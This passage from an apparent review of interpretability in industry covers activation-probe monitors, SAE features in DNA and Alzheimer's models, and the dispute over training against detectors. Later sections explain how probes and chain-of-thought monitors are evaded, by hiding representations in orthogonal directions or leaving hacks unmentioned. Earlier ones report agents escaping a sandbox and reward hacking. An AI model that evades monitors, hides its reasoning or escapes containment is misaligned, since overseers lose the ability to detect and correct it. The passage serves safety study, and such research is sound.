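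OpenAI's internal monitoring has more than two stages. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes activation probes as the first. Other models then review the flagged model's reasoning and tool use, and AI agents can read the full record before deciding whether to involve a person. OpenAI replayed a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In the replay, the new system raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face's systems. This is good evidence for layered monitoring, but it doesn't show how much the probes contributed.

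Cunningham and colleagues warn that an attacker who gets past a low-compute first-stage probe also avoids the stronger model behind it. They had not tested their own probes against attackers trying to evade them.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google doesn't sell its probes separately, but they protect Gemini, which it does sell. Kramár and colleagues have published more about the probes' failures than a vendor probably would. They trained the probes on 3,175 examples, none with long inputs, because training on those cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens, with a harmful request placed before, after or among large amounts of code.

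The simple averaging probe missed 14 per cent of short attacks and 99 per cent of long ones. A request of 20 tokens contributes only 20 of the 900,000 or so lists in the average, so the surrounding code largely determines the score. The probe the team selected slides a window of ten tokens along the input, takes a weighted average within each window, and uses the highest result as its score. It missed 3 per cent of the long attacks.

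Using the highest score risks false alarms, since a long input gives the probe hundreds of thousands of chances to raise one. One design that took the highest-scoring tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82 per cent of the harmless long inputs, compared with 1.2 per cent for the selected probe.

Whether the probe beats a language model depends on the weights described earlier. By the published measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weighted error of 2.04 per cent and the selected probe 2.64 per cent. The team originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but this produced thresholds that let too many attacks through, so they raised it to 5. They also report the results under the old weights, where the probe had the lower error, at 0.88 per cent against 1.32 per cent. A buyer who sees only a headline comparison should ask how the seller weighted each type of error.

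The combined system used the probe for the clear cases at both ends of its scale and sent the doubtful ones in the middle to Flash. With about 8 per cent of prompts going to Flash, the error was lower than for either method alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. In the system of Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, the probe could clear a prompt on its own but needed a second check to reject one.

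When another Gemini model rewrote the attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42 per cent of them and Flash missed 21 per cent. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against people who adapt to the defence. Google still put probes into the public versions of Gemini, which makes sense if the aim is to make misuse harder and more expensive.

### Rakuten's filter for personal data

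Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. It couldn't train on its customers' real details, so the training data had to be synthetic. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes tests of several kinds of probes trained on synthetic messages, in English and Japanese, that had to work on real ones.

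The winning probe reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model that runs alongside the one that answers the customer. An SAE converts the activations at one layer into 32,768 features, and a classifier uses them to decide whether each token belongs to a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. Rakuten therefore has to pay for a second model, but it saves money because that model is small and doesn't have to write an answer.

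Goodfire says the probe found personal data with accuracy comparable to GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1, at a tenth of the cost of the first and a five-hundredth of the cost of the second. When the team asked Llama 3.1 8B to find the data, the model scored 51 per cent on F1, a measure that penalises both missed items and false alarms. The probe reading the same model's activations scored 96 per cent.

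A model can hold information that it fails to use when asked for it. But the probe did less well against a small model trained for the task, which is a fairer comparison. A fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, which is much smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, found exactly the right stretch of text as often as the probe did, and was better at finding at least half of it.

Goodfire, which published this comparison, concedes that fine-tuning is the better choice for some purposes. It argues that probes are easier to add. Once a company is running the small model, a second or a tenth probe costs almost nothing and can't affect the first, whereas retraining a fine-tuned model for a new task may damage its performance on the old one. This is a good reason to choose probes if a company has dozens of rules to enforce, but a poor one if it has only one rule.

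In the same study, SAE probes generalised better than ordinary probes from invented to real messages, although most earlier comparisons had favoured ordinary probes. Goodfire's researchers were surprised and offered several possible reasons, including the Japanese text and the need to judge every token rather than a whole prompt. On English text alone, the SAE probes had no advantage. Few academics could have run this test, because they have no access to private customer messages. For the same reason, nobody outside the two companies can repeat it.

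Rakuten deployed the SAE probes in 2025. Goodfire calls this the first known case of a business using SAEs to guard a language model.

### Engineering before and after customers

Interpretability started becoming more like engineering before it had many customers. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) was both an essay and a recruitment notice. The team had 18 members and wanted to hire at least five more senior engineers, because it expected engineering to be one of the main limits on progress.

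Its first example was shuffling. An SAE must train on activations in random order, or it will learn patterns that come only from their order. By the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team had 100 terabytes of activations in 100 billion records. Each shuffling job had to read all of them to produce its share of the shuffled data, and this took days.

In the new method, each job took a portion of the data, shuffled it and split it into 100 files. The first files from all the jobs together held the first hundredth of the final order, the second files held the next hundredth, and so on. Each of these sets still needed shuffling, so the jobs could repeat the process until a set was small enough to fit into one machine's memory. Anthropic acknowledged that a computer scientist would find nothing new in this, but the research couldn't continue without it.

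Another example was finding the passages of text that most strongly activated each of several million features. Anthropic did both jobs to study large models, which produce enormous amounts of data, and not to sell the results. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (2026) deals with the same difficulty in a model with a trillion parameters. By then, the systems worth studying also reasoned over many steps and used outside tools.

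Running a monitor for customers creates demands beyond those of scale, and the product must also pass the demanding tests expected of academic research. An academic paper has to show that a probe works on data unlike its training data and compares well with other methods. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* were trained on artificial examples, worked on varied real ones, and performed as well as medium-sized language models while using about a million times less computation.

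A product must also work at a tolerable false-alarm rate. Academic papers often report AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen bad example a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect probe scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all users, so a probe can have an excellent AUROC and still be useless in deployment. Cunningham and colleagues changed the measure to count only false-alarm rates between 0.1 and 10 per cent, weighting the range from 0.1 to 1 per cent as heavily as the range from 1 to 10. Business needs improved the evidence here, and academics could easily adopt the same measure.

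Monitoring a deployed model can also add delay, a problem that a paper can leave out. A probe on the model's output can score each token as the model writes it, while a separate classifier always lags by at least one step. Adding a second stage delays only the users whose sessions the probe flags.

Long inputs are the clearest example of what the usual academic tests leave out. Kramár and colleagues also compared their probes on 12 public datasets, using an open-weight Google model. On these, an ordinary attention probe, which learns which tokens to give more weight, did as well as any other design. On Gemini, the same type of probe had missed 88 per cent of the long attacks. A researcher with only the public datasets would have had no reason to look for a better design.

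Probes aren't the right tool for most classification. In a LessWrong discussion alongside *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one of the Gemini paper's co-authors advised using a language model most of the time and a probe only in particular situations.

### Whether a monitor explains the model

One answer is that a monitor explains nothing, since its output is a score that a host can act on without knowing what produced it. Good test results don't establish that the probe is detecting what its name suggests. *Probing is not enough* examines a probe that was supposed to detect whether a model was aware of being monitored. The probe had a perfect AUROC of 1.00, but it had learned to recognise a single tag in the prompts. Removing the tag reduced the AUROC to 0.50, no better than chance, while removing a random piece of text of the same length made little difference.

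Building a monitor can also lead to a discovery about the model. Goodfire's researchers looked for a sign of reward hacking by averaging the activations for simple artificial examples of cheating code and of honest code, then subtracting one average from the other. They then searched ordinary internet text for the passages that most strongly activated the resulting direction. One passage described manufacturers who design computers to be fast in speed tests but not in ordinary use. Another described an AI system that hid information in an image so that it could cheat at its task later.

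Neither passage resembles the code that produced the direction, but both are about gaming a measure. This is good evidence that the model has a general representation of gaming a measure, and that the probe isn't just detecting a quirk of the examples. It doesn't show that this representation influences whether the model cheats, so it doesn't fully support Goodfire's claim that models "know" they are reward hacking. A steering experiment could test that claim.

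Customers have a practical reason to pay for this kind of check. A probe that has learned to recognise a tag will fail when someone changes the tag, and its earlier detection and false-alarm rates will not reveal this weakness. Goodfire left the check out of its Rakuten study. It wrote that the features behind the personal-data probe were easy to interpret but did not report those results, and Rakuten deployed the probe without waiting for Goodfire to publish them.

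## Interpretability of scientific models: genomics and Alzheimer's disease

Rakuten could use its filter without knowing what the features meant, but some of Goodfire's other partners train models on scientific data and want to learn biology from those models. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) criticise interpretability research for mostly describing what models learn in terms of concepts people already have. They tried to extract new concepts from a chess program and teach them to people. Goodfire now offers something similar to laboratories and medical companies.

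### Features in a DNA model

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, released Evo 2 in February 2025. It works like a language model for DNA, predicting the next letter of a sequence from the letters before it. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that Arc and its partners trained it on 9.3 trillion letters from all the main branches of life, without labels showing where genes begin or what they do.

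Goodfire trained an SAE on the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of the model. The training data were activations from a billion letters of DNA, half from organisms such as animals and plants and half from simpler ones such as bacteria. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* explains that the team tried several layers and chose the 26th of 32 because its features looked the most biologically interesting. To find the feature for a concept, the researchers took DNA that biologists had already labelled with that concept and looked for features that were more active there than elsewhere.

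Brixi and colleagues found features in Evo 2 for the coding parts of genes, for the boundaries between the parts that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out, and for helices in the proteins that the DNA encodes. One feature, f/19746, was active on prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. It was also active on CRISPR spacers, the snippets of viral DNA that bacteria keep from past infections, even after the team scrambled the spacers' letters. They concluded that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses and hasn't simply memorised viral sequences. The feature can therefore be active where there is no viral sequence, so a biologist can't treat its activity as proof of a virus.

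Researchers can seldom check a language model's features this well. They usually read the passages that activate a feature and judge what they have in common, and nobody has an independent record of where a concept such as "gaming a measure" occurs in ordinary text. Biologists, however, had annotated the *E. coli* genome long before Evo 2 existed. The team also successfully used the gene-structure features to annotate the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data. Mammoths have living relatives, so this tested the features on an unseen genome but not on unfamiliar biology.

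*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* applies the same kind of check more systematically, in 55 tests against annotations of the human genome. SAE features were easier to interpret than Evo 2's raw activations in 42 of the tests, and in 26 of those their F1 scores were above 0.7.

In *LAMBDA*, researchers outside the collaboration (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it picked out the prophages cleanly, while in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the feature scored 0.636, an ordinary classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and geNomad, an established program that does not use Evo 2, scored about 0.79.

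That is a respectable result for a feature that the SAE learned without labels, but geNomad is the better tool for finding prophages. In the original paper, Brixi and colleagues pointed to regions where the feature was active but geNomad had found no virus, and suggested that interpretability could improve genome annotation. The scores weaken that suggestion, because geNomad will more often be right when the two disagree. geNomad will sometimes be wrong, since existing annotations have gaps. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 unannotated regions that at least two models had flagged as viral, and judged 22 likely to be prophages.

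Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) reports that in laboratory experiments, 16 of 285 viruses designed with the model could reproduce and attack the intended bacteria. This is strong evidence about the model's designs but little evidence about the SAE features, which the experiments did not test. Goodfire described its own attempts to design DNA by steering features as early work. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* gives a reason for caution about steering, because it found that a feature in antibody models could closely match a biological concept without giving researchers reliable control over what the model generated.

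### Fragment lengths and Alzheimer's disease

Searching by concept is of limited use to a customer who wants a discovery, because the researcher must already have the concept. Prima Mente, the medical AI company, had a model that could detect Alzheimer's disease from blood, but didn't know how the model did it. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* says that Prima Mente had thousands of possible biomarkers and limited laboratory time, and wanted to know which to test first.

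The model, Pleiades, has 7 billion parameters. Prima Mente trained it on human DNA sequences and their methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Blood contains short fragments of DNA from dying cells, and a classifier built on Pleiades combines information from many fragments to predict whether a person has Alzheimer's. The data came from an Oxford University study of 81 people, about half of them with the disease. The researchers tested the classifier on 25 people from a separate group called OPTIMA, who differed in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them.

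Goodfire and Prima Mente describe the analysis in their January 2026 report, *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. Probes showed that the model's last layer held accurate information about each fragment's methylation and length. The team then trained an SAE on the same layer to find out which information the classifier used, and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths, but Goodfire found no systematic work on them in Alzheimer's.

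The team also plotted the activations and found that fragments of increasing length lay along a U-shaped curve. It reported that the curve had a distinctive shape at 167 letters, the length of DNA associated with one nucleosome (the protein spool that DNA winds around). This evidence is weaker than it looks because the report describes the curvature at that length as a minimum in one passage and a peak in another.

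The team's most useful step was to build simple statistical models without Pleiades. For the first, they calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They repeatedly resampled the training data, kept the 11 measures that were useful in at least 90 per cent of the resamples, and fitted the model to those. They did the same with methylation and with estimates of which cell types the fragments came from.

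| Measurements used | AUROC on the test group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did best of the three, but 25 people are too few to be confident that it is better than methylation. The interval for methylation alone extends to 0.79, above the result for fragment length. If the test group had 12 patients and 13 healthy people, a change in one patient's score could move the AUROC by as much as 0.08. On data from people with Parkinson's disease, the combined model scored 0.51, no better than chance. That is consistent with a signal specific to Alzheimer's, but a model that had learned a quirk of the Alzheimer's samples would also have failed on the Parkinson's data.

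Goodfire's research report describes the work as an early proof of concept. This is fairer than the bolder claim on the company's *Life Sciences* marketing page, which calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

### From a correlation to a mechanism

The main scientific question is why fragment length predicts Alzheimer's, and neither the SAE analysis nor a much larger test group could answer it. The analysis is evidence about what the classifier relies on, and the test group is evidence that fragment length predicts the disease in new patients. Alzheimer's might change how cells die and how their DNA breaks up, or the patients' samples might differ for an unrelated reason, such as how a clinic handled the blood. Goodfire calls this the "interpretability-to-biology gap" and says that only experiments can close it.

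*Decode-gLM*, a study of another DNA model, shows that a real feature can reflect the data instead of nature. The model's developers had excluded viral genomes from its training data, yet the researchers found an SAE feature for a piece of viral DNA, which they traced to contamination in the reference databases.

How much the gap matters depends on what the customer wants to do. A blood test can rely on a marker that nobody understands if it keeps working in new groups of patients, but a drug has to act on something that contributes to the disease, because altering a consequence of Alzheimer's wouldn't treat it. Prima Mente wants both diagnostic tests and drug targets, and the result helps more with the tests. The result may also have been worth paying for if it only improved the order in which the company runs its experiments, which requires far less certainty than a scientific claim does.

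Goodfire says that validation in larger groups is under way, but it has reported no test by anyone outside the collaboration. GEN, a biotechnology news site, reports that Prima Mente is using Pleiades in a clinical study at 15 sites in Britain. That study could show whether the model is useful to doctors, but it might not settle whether fragment length is the reason. An outside laboratory could investigate that without Pleiades by measuring fragment lengths in its own patients' blood. In this respect, the claim is easier to test than most findings about a language model.

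### Teaching a chess program's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, and tested their findings on people. They did the work at Google DeepMind with no customer involved. McGrath, one of the researchers, had moved to Goodfire by the time a journal published the work as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

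When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares the line of play it prefers with worse ones. The researchers searched one layer's activations, z, for a direction v that used as few neurons as possible and made v·z higher at each step of the preferred line than at the same step of the worse ones. They treated each such direction as a candidate concept, a possible reason for the plan. Unlike the search in Evo 2, this method did not require a list of concepts that people already had.

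The method produced far too many candidates, so the team filtered them in two stages. In the first, an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero studied positions that illustrated a concept and then tried to match the stronger version's moves in new positions. It learned more from these than from randomly chosen control positions. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second stage kept only directions that fitted the activations from AlphaZero's own games better than those from human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder. Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both stages.

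Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44, the last a gain of one puzzle. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards.

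The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on ordinary puzzles, and the second set may have been easier than the first. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues rightly call the human study preliminary in the published abstract. Still, this kind of test is demanding, because a concept the researchers had only imagined would be unlikely to help an expert solve new problems. Orgad and colleagues list the study among the few in interpretability that both propose a precise use and show that it works. They put methods for verifying scientific models in a lower group, whose uses researchers have specified but not yet validated.

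Chess is also an easier subject for interpretability research than Alzheimer's disease. AlphaZero's strength gives good reason to trust its moves, and a grandmaster can examine one in minutes, whereas a claim about Alzheimer's takes longer to check.

### Domain experts and the ownership of results

All three projects needed people who knew the subject. Arc's biologists worked with Goodfire on Evo 2, and Goodfire's researchers joined Prima Mente's team. After a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, one participant argued that a shortage of such collaborators was the main reason traditional interpretability had led to so little action. His best example was a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. The model was simple enough for anyone to read, but recognising the pattern as dangerous took medical knowledge. Asthma patients had done better because hospitals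 treated them more intensively, so a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have killed some of them.

The chess study is a partial counterexample, since automatic filters discarded nearly all the candidates before a grandmaster saw any. But the filters could not test whether a person would find the remaining concepts useful. Experts are also needed to find failures. For example, it took specialists in bacterial genomes to show how unevenly Evo 2's prophage feature worked. The need for experts gives commercial work an advantage, because a customer with its own laboratory supplies both the experts and a reason for them to spend time on the project. The customer also largely chooses the question. Goodfire studied Alzheimer's because Prima Mente had built a model to detect it.

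The partner also strongly influences what outsiders can check. Arc released Evo 2's parameters, code and training data under an open licence, and the SAE is available to download from Hugging Face's *Sparse Autoencoders for Evo 2* page. Lindsey and colleagues needed these releases to test the prophage feature. The main paper, whose authors include Goodfire staff, appeared in *Nature* in March 2026.

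Goodfire published the Alzheimer's report, co-written with Prima Mente, on its own website. It also presented the result as a customer story that ends with an invitation to get in touch. Goodfire does not say in either account who owns the rights to the biomarkers or what Prima Mente paid. It has promised to publish the experimental results later, and the two companies will decide when to do so and how much to include.

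## Using interpretability to shape training, and the dispute over it

Goodfire examined Evo 2 and Pleiades after their makers had trained them. It also wants to use interpretability during training to influence what a model learns. McGrath, its chief scientist, set out this plan, which he called intentional design, in February 2026, the month of the company's $150 million funding round. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* presents his case for it.

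The essay started an argument on AI safety forums, where many people believe that developers should never train a model on the output of the tools they use to check it. On that view, Goodfire was proposing a business that would make the field's tools less reliable.

### From guess and check to choosing what a model learns

McGrath describes current training as guess and check. Developers choose the data and the objective, train the model, test it, adjust the set-up and train again, hoping that the tests catch everything that matters. Engineers would call this open-loop control, like a heater that runs on a timer whatever the temperature. McGrath wants something closer to a thermostat, with interpretability tools that show what a model is about to learn from each example so that developers can intervene before it does.

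Models learn more from training examples than anyone intends. A worked maths solution also contains a writing style, stock phrases and perhaps a string that the model memorises word for word. McGrath points to research by Owain Evans's group on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. Developers usually respond with larger and more varied datasets to dilute the accidental patterns. This is harder in reinforcement learning because the model generates its own attempts, which nobody can read in advance, and a score determines which kinds become more likely.

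McGrath expects most of the early benefit to come after the main phase of training, when a model already has most of its concepts and developers are shaping how it uses them. He doesn't propose writing networks by hand.

### A probe as the reward

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tested one form of the idea at Goodfire. They wanted Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, to hallucinate less, meaning to present fewer false statements as fact. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A program can score a maths answer, but checking each claim in a long answer about history takes a capable model with a search engine, which is slow and expensive. The team checked a sample this way, then trained probes to predict the results at lower cost.

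The sample came from about 20,000 questions designed to produce long answers on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers, searched the web and marked each claim as supported or hallucinated. One probe was trained on these labels to locate claims, and another to estimate the probability that a claim was false. When that probability is high, the system asks the model in a separate prompt to maintain, retract or correct the claim.

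Two more probes score the model's response, one for retractions and one for corrections. They are separate because a good retraction only has to identify the error and admit uncertainty, while a good correction also has to supply the right fact. The reward is l × s × p, where l is how readable the response is, s is how well it stays on the subject, and p is the probe's score. The original Gemma rates l and s from the text. Because the terms are multiplied, gibberish gets almost no reward even if the probe scores it highly. The team also steered training towards a ratio of 60 corrections to 40 retractions, because retractions are easier to learn.

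The model in training writes the response. A copy of the original Gemma, with its weights frozen, processes the same text, and the probe reads this copy's activations rather than those of the model in training. Much of the later dispute is about this choice.

Prasad and colleagues report 58 per cent fewer hallucinations from a system that combines a retrained model with monitoring probes. The system runs the probes during each answer, generates 32 possible responses to each suspect claim, and inserts the best one before the model continues. Training alone reduced hallucinations in the model's unaided answers by 10 per cent. Inserting the responses accounted for another 35 points by reducing errors in the rest of the answer, and the remaining 13 points came from errors that the responses resolved. The original Gemma, with the same monitor and inserted responses but no training on a probe,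 hallucinated roughly 31 per cent less, which is about half the headline reduction.

The 10 per cent looks like a real improvement. A model can hallucinate less by making fewer claims, but the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer and the original made 63.6. (With inserted responses the number fell to 59.1, which explains some of that larger gain.) On ten standard benchmarks, the trained model's biggest drop was two points, on MMLU. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9 per cent of the time.

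The complete system caught 56 per cent of hallucinations. It corrected 22 per cent of those and properly retracted another 36 per cent, so it still missed or mishandled about two-thirds of the total.

The savings were much larger. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, and the team estimated that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064. This is the 90-fold saving that Goodfire advertises. Gemini with search is an expensive judge, though, and Prasad and colleagues also tested a cheap one by having Gemma grade its own responses from 1 to 10. With 256 responses to choose from, the probes' choices were right nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's. As in the Rakuten study, the activations held information that was missing from the same model's prompted answers.

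One weakness is that Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the final results. If Gemini consistently labels a certain kind of false claim as true, the probes will have learned the same error and the evaluation won't reveal it. The team checked labels by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### Leaving out part of an update

McGrath's other mechanism acts on the training update. For each example, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction to change the model's parameters to improve its prediction. An ordinary update applies the whole gradient, but McGrath wants to divide it into parts with recognisable meanings so that the developer can choose which to apply.

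His example is a text in which someone does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Training a model on many such texts makes it better at maths but also makes it talk like a pirate. To separate the two, Goodfire calculates f(d·g) for each SAE feature at each token, where f is the feature's strength, d is its direction and g is the gradient with respect to the activations. Averaging this over the text shows how strongly the example bears on each feature. The resulting list of features included maths and pirate speech, as expected, but also encouraging language and "transitional phrases beginning with So".

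McGrath says that simply deleting the pirate part, by replacing g with g − (g·d)d, where d has length 1, fails. The training text is still full of pirate speech, so a model that talks like a pirate still predicts it better, and training finds another combination of activations that produces the same style. He calls the general principle "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient).

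Preventative steering, one of the methods McGrath lists as an inspiration, is one way to follow that principle. The developer adds the pirate direction to the activations during training. The model then already predicts the pirate style well, so training does little to build the style into the weights, and the style goes away when the developer stops adding the direction.

McGrath admits that a developer could solve the pirate problem without this approach, for instance by rewriting the solutions in plain English. But his approach needs no extra data and could work on each example separately. He suggests that a language model with a written constitution could eventually monitor each update and select what to keep. Goodfire's essay gives no experimental results for selective updates, so there is much less evidence for them than for probe rewards.

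McGrath also thinks intentional design would give interpretability a measure of success it has lacked, which is whether the tools make training produce the desired result. This is a better test than asking whether features are easy to read, and a customer could apply it too. It is also very different from what Olah and colleagues wanted in 2020, a way to judge whether claims about a network were true. The hallucination experiment passes McGrath's test, yet Prasad and colleagues describe the mechanisms behind the improvement as "elusive". They suspect that an inserted correction changes the model's beliefs about the rest of its answer, but they had made only a preliminary attempt to test this.

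### How a model can come to evade a detector

Goodfire's critics invoked a norm against what the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz named "the most forbidden technique". Long quotes his version of the norm in *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique*. Under this version, developers may train a model on its output, but never on the method it used to produce that output or on what they find by analysing the method, because that analysis is how they discover misbehaviour.

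Suppose a model sometimes cheats, and its activations represent cheating along a direction W₁. A probe with weights w detects this because w·W₁ is large. If the developer penalises high probe scores during training, the model can learn to cheat less. Training can also move the information to a direction W₂ for which w·W₂ = 0, while later layers adjust to read it from there. The probe then gives a low score although the model still cheats. A layer with thousands of dimensions has thousands of independent directions that don't affect a single linear probe's score.

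Cheating often earns more reward than honest work, so training favours cheating that goes undetected. If an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, a cheating attempt earns 1, and the penalty for detection is 1, then detected cheating nets 0 and undetected cheating nets 1. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone. Its activations vary a little between attempts, so some cheating attempts happen to score low on the probe, and training makes those more common. The developer sees fewer alarms and concludes that the model has improved.

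The frozen copy prevents this. Changes to the trained model's own activations don't alter the copy's, so the trained model can affect the probe's score only through the words it writes. It could still learn to write false responses that the original Gemma mistakes for true ones, a weakness of any automated judge.

Prasad and colleagues found no sign that training had made the reward probes less effective. The probes selected good responses just as well when attached to the trained model as when attached to the frozen copy. McGrath adds that the method has kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that in this case the model could learn the behaviour more easily than it could learn to evade the probes, but they concede that more training could change that.

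However, using a frozen copy for this protection limits what the probe can detect, because it measures how the original model represents a text. This works for hallucinations, since the original Gemma has roughly the same knowledge as the trained one, but much less well for hidden intentions. If a model developed an aim during training and left no trace of it in its writing, the probe could not find it, because the copy would not have that aim. Many people in AI safety want interpretability mainly for detecting such hidden aims.

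Goodfire is not the only group to reward a model based on a detector's output. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) describes a system in which three agents plan a search, select evidence and write an answer. A critic estimates the risk of hallucination from attention features, and all three agents receive the same reward, which combines that estimate with the answer's F1 score against a reference answer. The reference gives some protection, since a wrong answer that the critic rates as low-risk still loses reward through its F1 score. Goodfire's experiment had no such reference during training, so it relied entirely on the probes. The critic is also frozen, but freezing a detector helps less than freezing the model it reads, as in the example above, where w never changed.

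### Replies on the forums

One commenter suggested that selective updates are structurally different from the forbidden technique. In the usual bad case, a developer detects and penalises a bad thought, and the model learns to have the same thought in a form the detector misses. Goodfire would instead divide the gradient by meaning and choose which parts to apply, so the model wouldn't be rewarded for hiding anything. The commenter wasn't sure that this difference mattered. Another replied that it would matter only if developers could identify and correctly interpret every part, which they can't, and that the pressure would otherwise move into the parts they don't understand.

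This objection is right about simply deleting a direction, and McGrath agrees. SAEs also reproduce activations imperfectly, so part of every gradient falls outside the labelled features. The objection is weaker against methods like preventative steering, which reduce the pressure to learn the unwanted behaviour and so leave less pressure to move elsewhere, though experiments are needed to measure how much less.

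A third commenter defended training with interpretability in general, while taking no position on Goodfire. The commenter argued that people seem to have an innate reward that responds to what they believe as well as to what they see. Someone who believes a distant friend is suffering feels bad, even without seeing it. In effect, the brain computes rewards from its own internal states, yet compassion doesn't wear away with age as people learn to evade it. The commenter concluded that some ways of connecting internal readings to rewards could be very good for safety and others very bad, and that the field lacks a theory to tell them apart. The analogy shows that such a system can be stable, but not how to build one. Another participant compared Goodfire's essay to a clever design for a perpetual motion machine.

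Amodei had proposed using interpretability as an independent test of a finished model, one it had not been trained on. McGrath takes most seriously the objection that training with interpretability could compromise this test, and suggests using some tools for training and others for testing. SAEs would suit training, where tools run constantly and so must use little compute. Testing happens once before release and can use slower methods, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length, or models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

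The split works only if the two sets of tools fail in different ways. McGrath acknowledges that the most successful tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so training that hid a behaviour from one tool might also hide it from the others. He called all the solutions hypothetical, and wrote on the forum that without a strong one he would not endorse using these techniques in a risky setting, such as training a leading company's next model. His main critic there welcomed the statement and agreed that the research was worth doing, but doubted that Goodfire was the right organisation to do it. The critic cited its commercial focus and the non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret, that it had asked employees to sign. McGrath answered that the company's standard paperwork no longer included these agreements, and accepted that it would lose some trust over the matter.

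### Google's accidental penalty

Eight months later, Google published some of the most specific figures available on what happens when a developer breaks the norm. The figures concern the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, not its activations. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to that reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and wasn't part of any production model.

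During training, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while terms related to reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen an apparent improvement. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the 26 per cent applies to the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46, while mentioned hacks fell only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused hacks to go unmentioned, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking.

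OpenAI had found something similar when it deliberately trained agents against a monitor of their written reasoning. *CoT Monitoring* reported that a small amount of this training produced more capable and better-behaved agents, while too much taught them to hide their intentions and go on cheating. Goodfire's experiment ran for 360 steps, so it might belong to the early stage, when training on a detector still helps.

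Accidents of this kind have been common. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticised Anthropic for several and praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding them. OpenAI then disclosed that some of its own graders had seen models' reasoning during training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences, including its evidence that the mistake had not made the models harder to monitor. Breaking the norm therefore doesn't always do visible damage, and the extent of the damage probably depends on how strong the training pressure is and what the grader rewards.

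According to the policy quoted in Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. It does use their findings to repair training environments, so if a monitor reveals that a model can cheat on a task, engineers fix the task. This provides some of the benefit McGrath wants with far less pressure on the monitor, but only for faults that someone can trace to a particular task.

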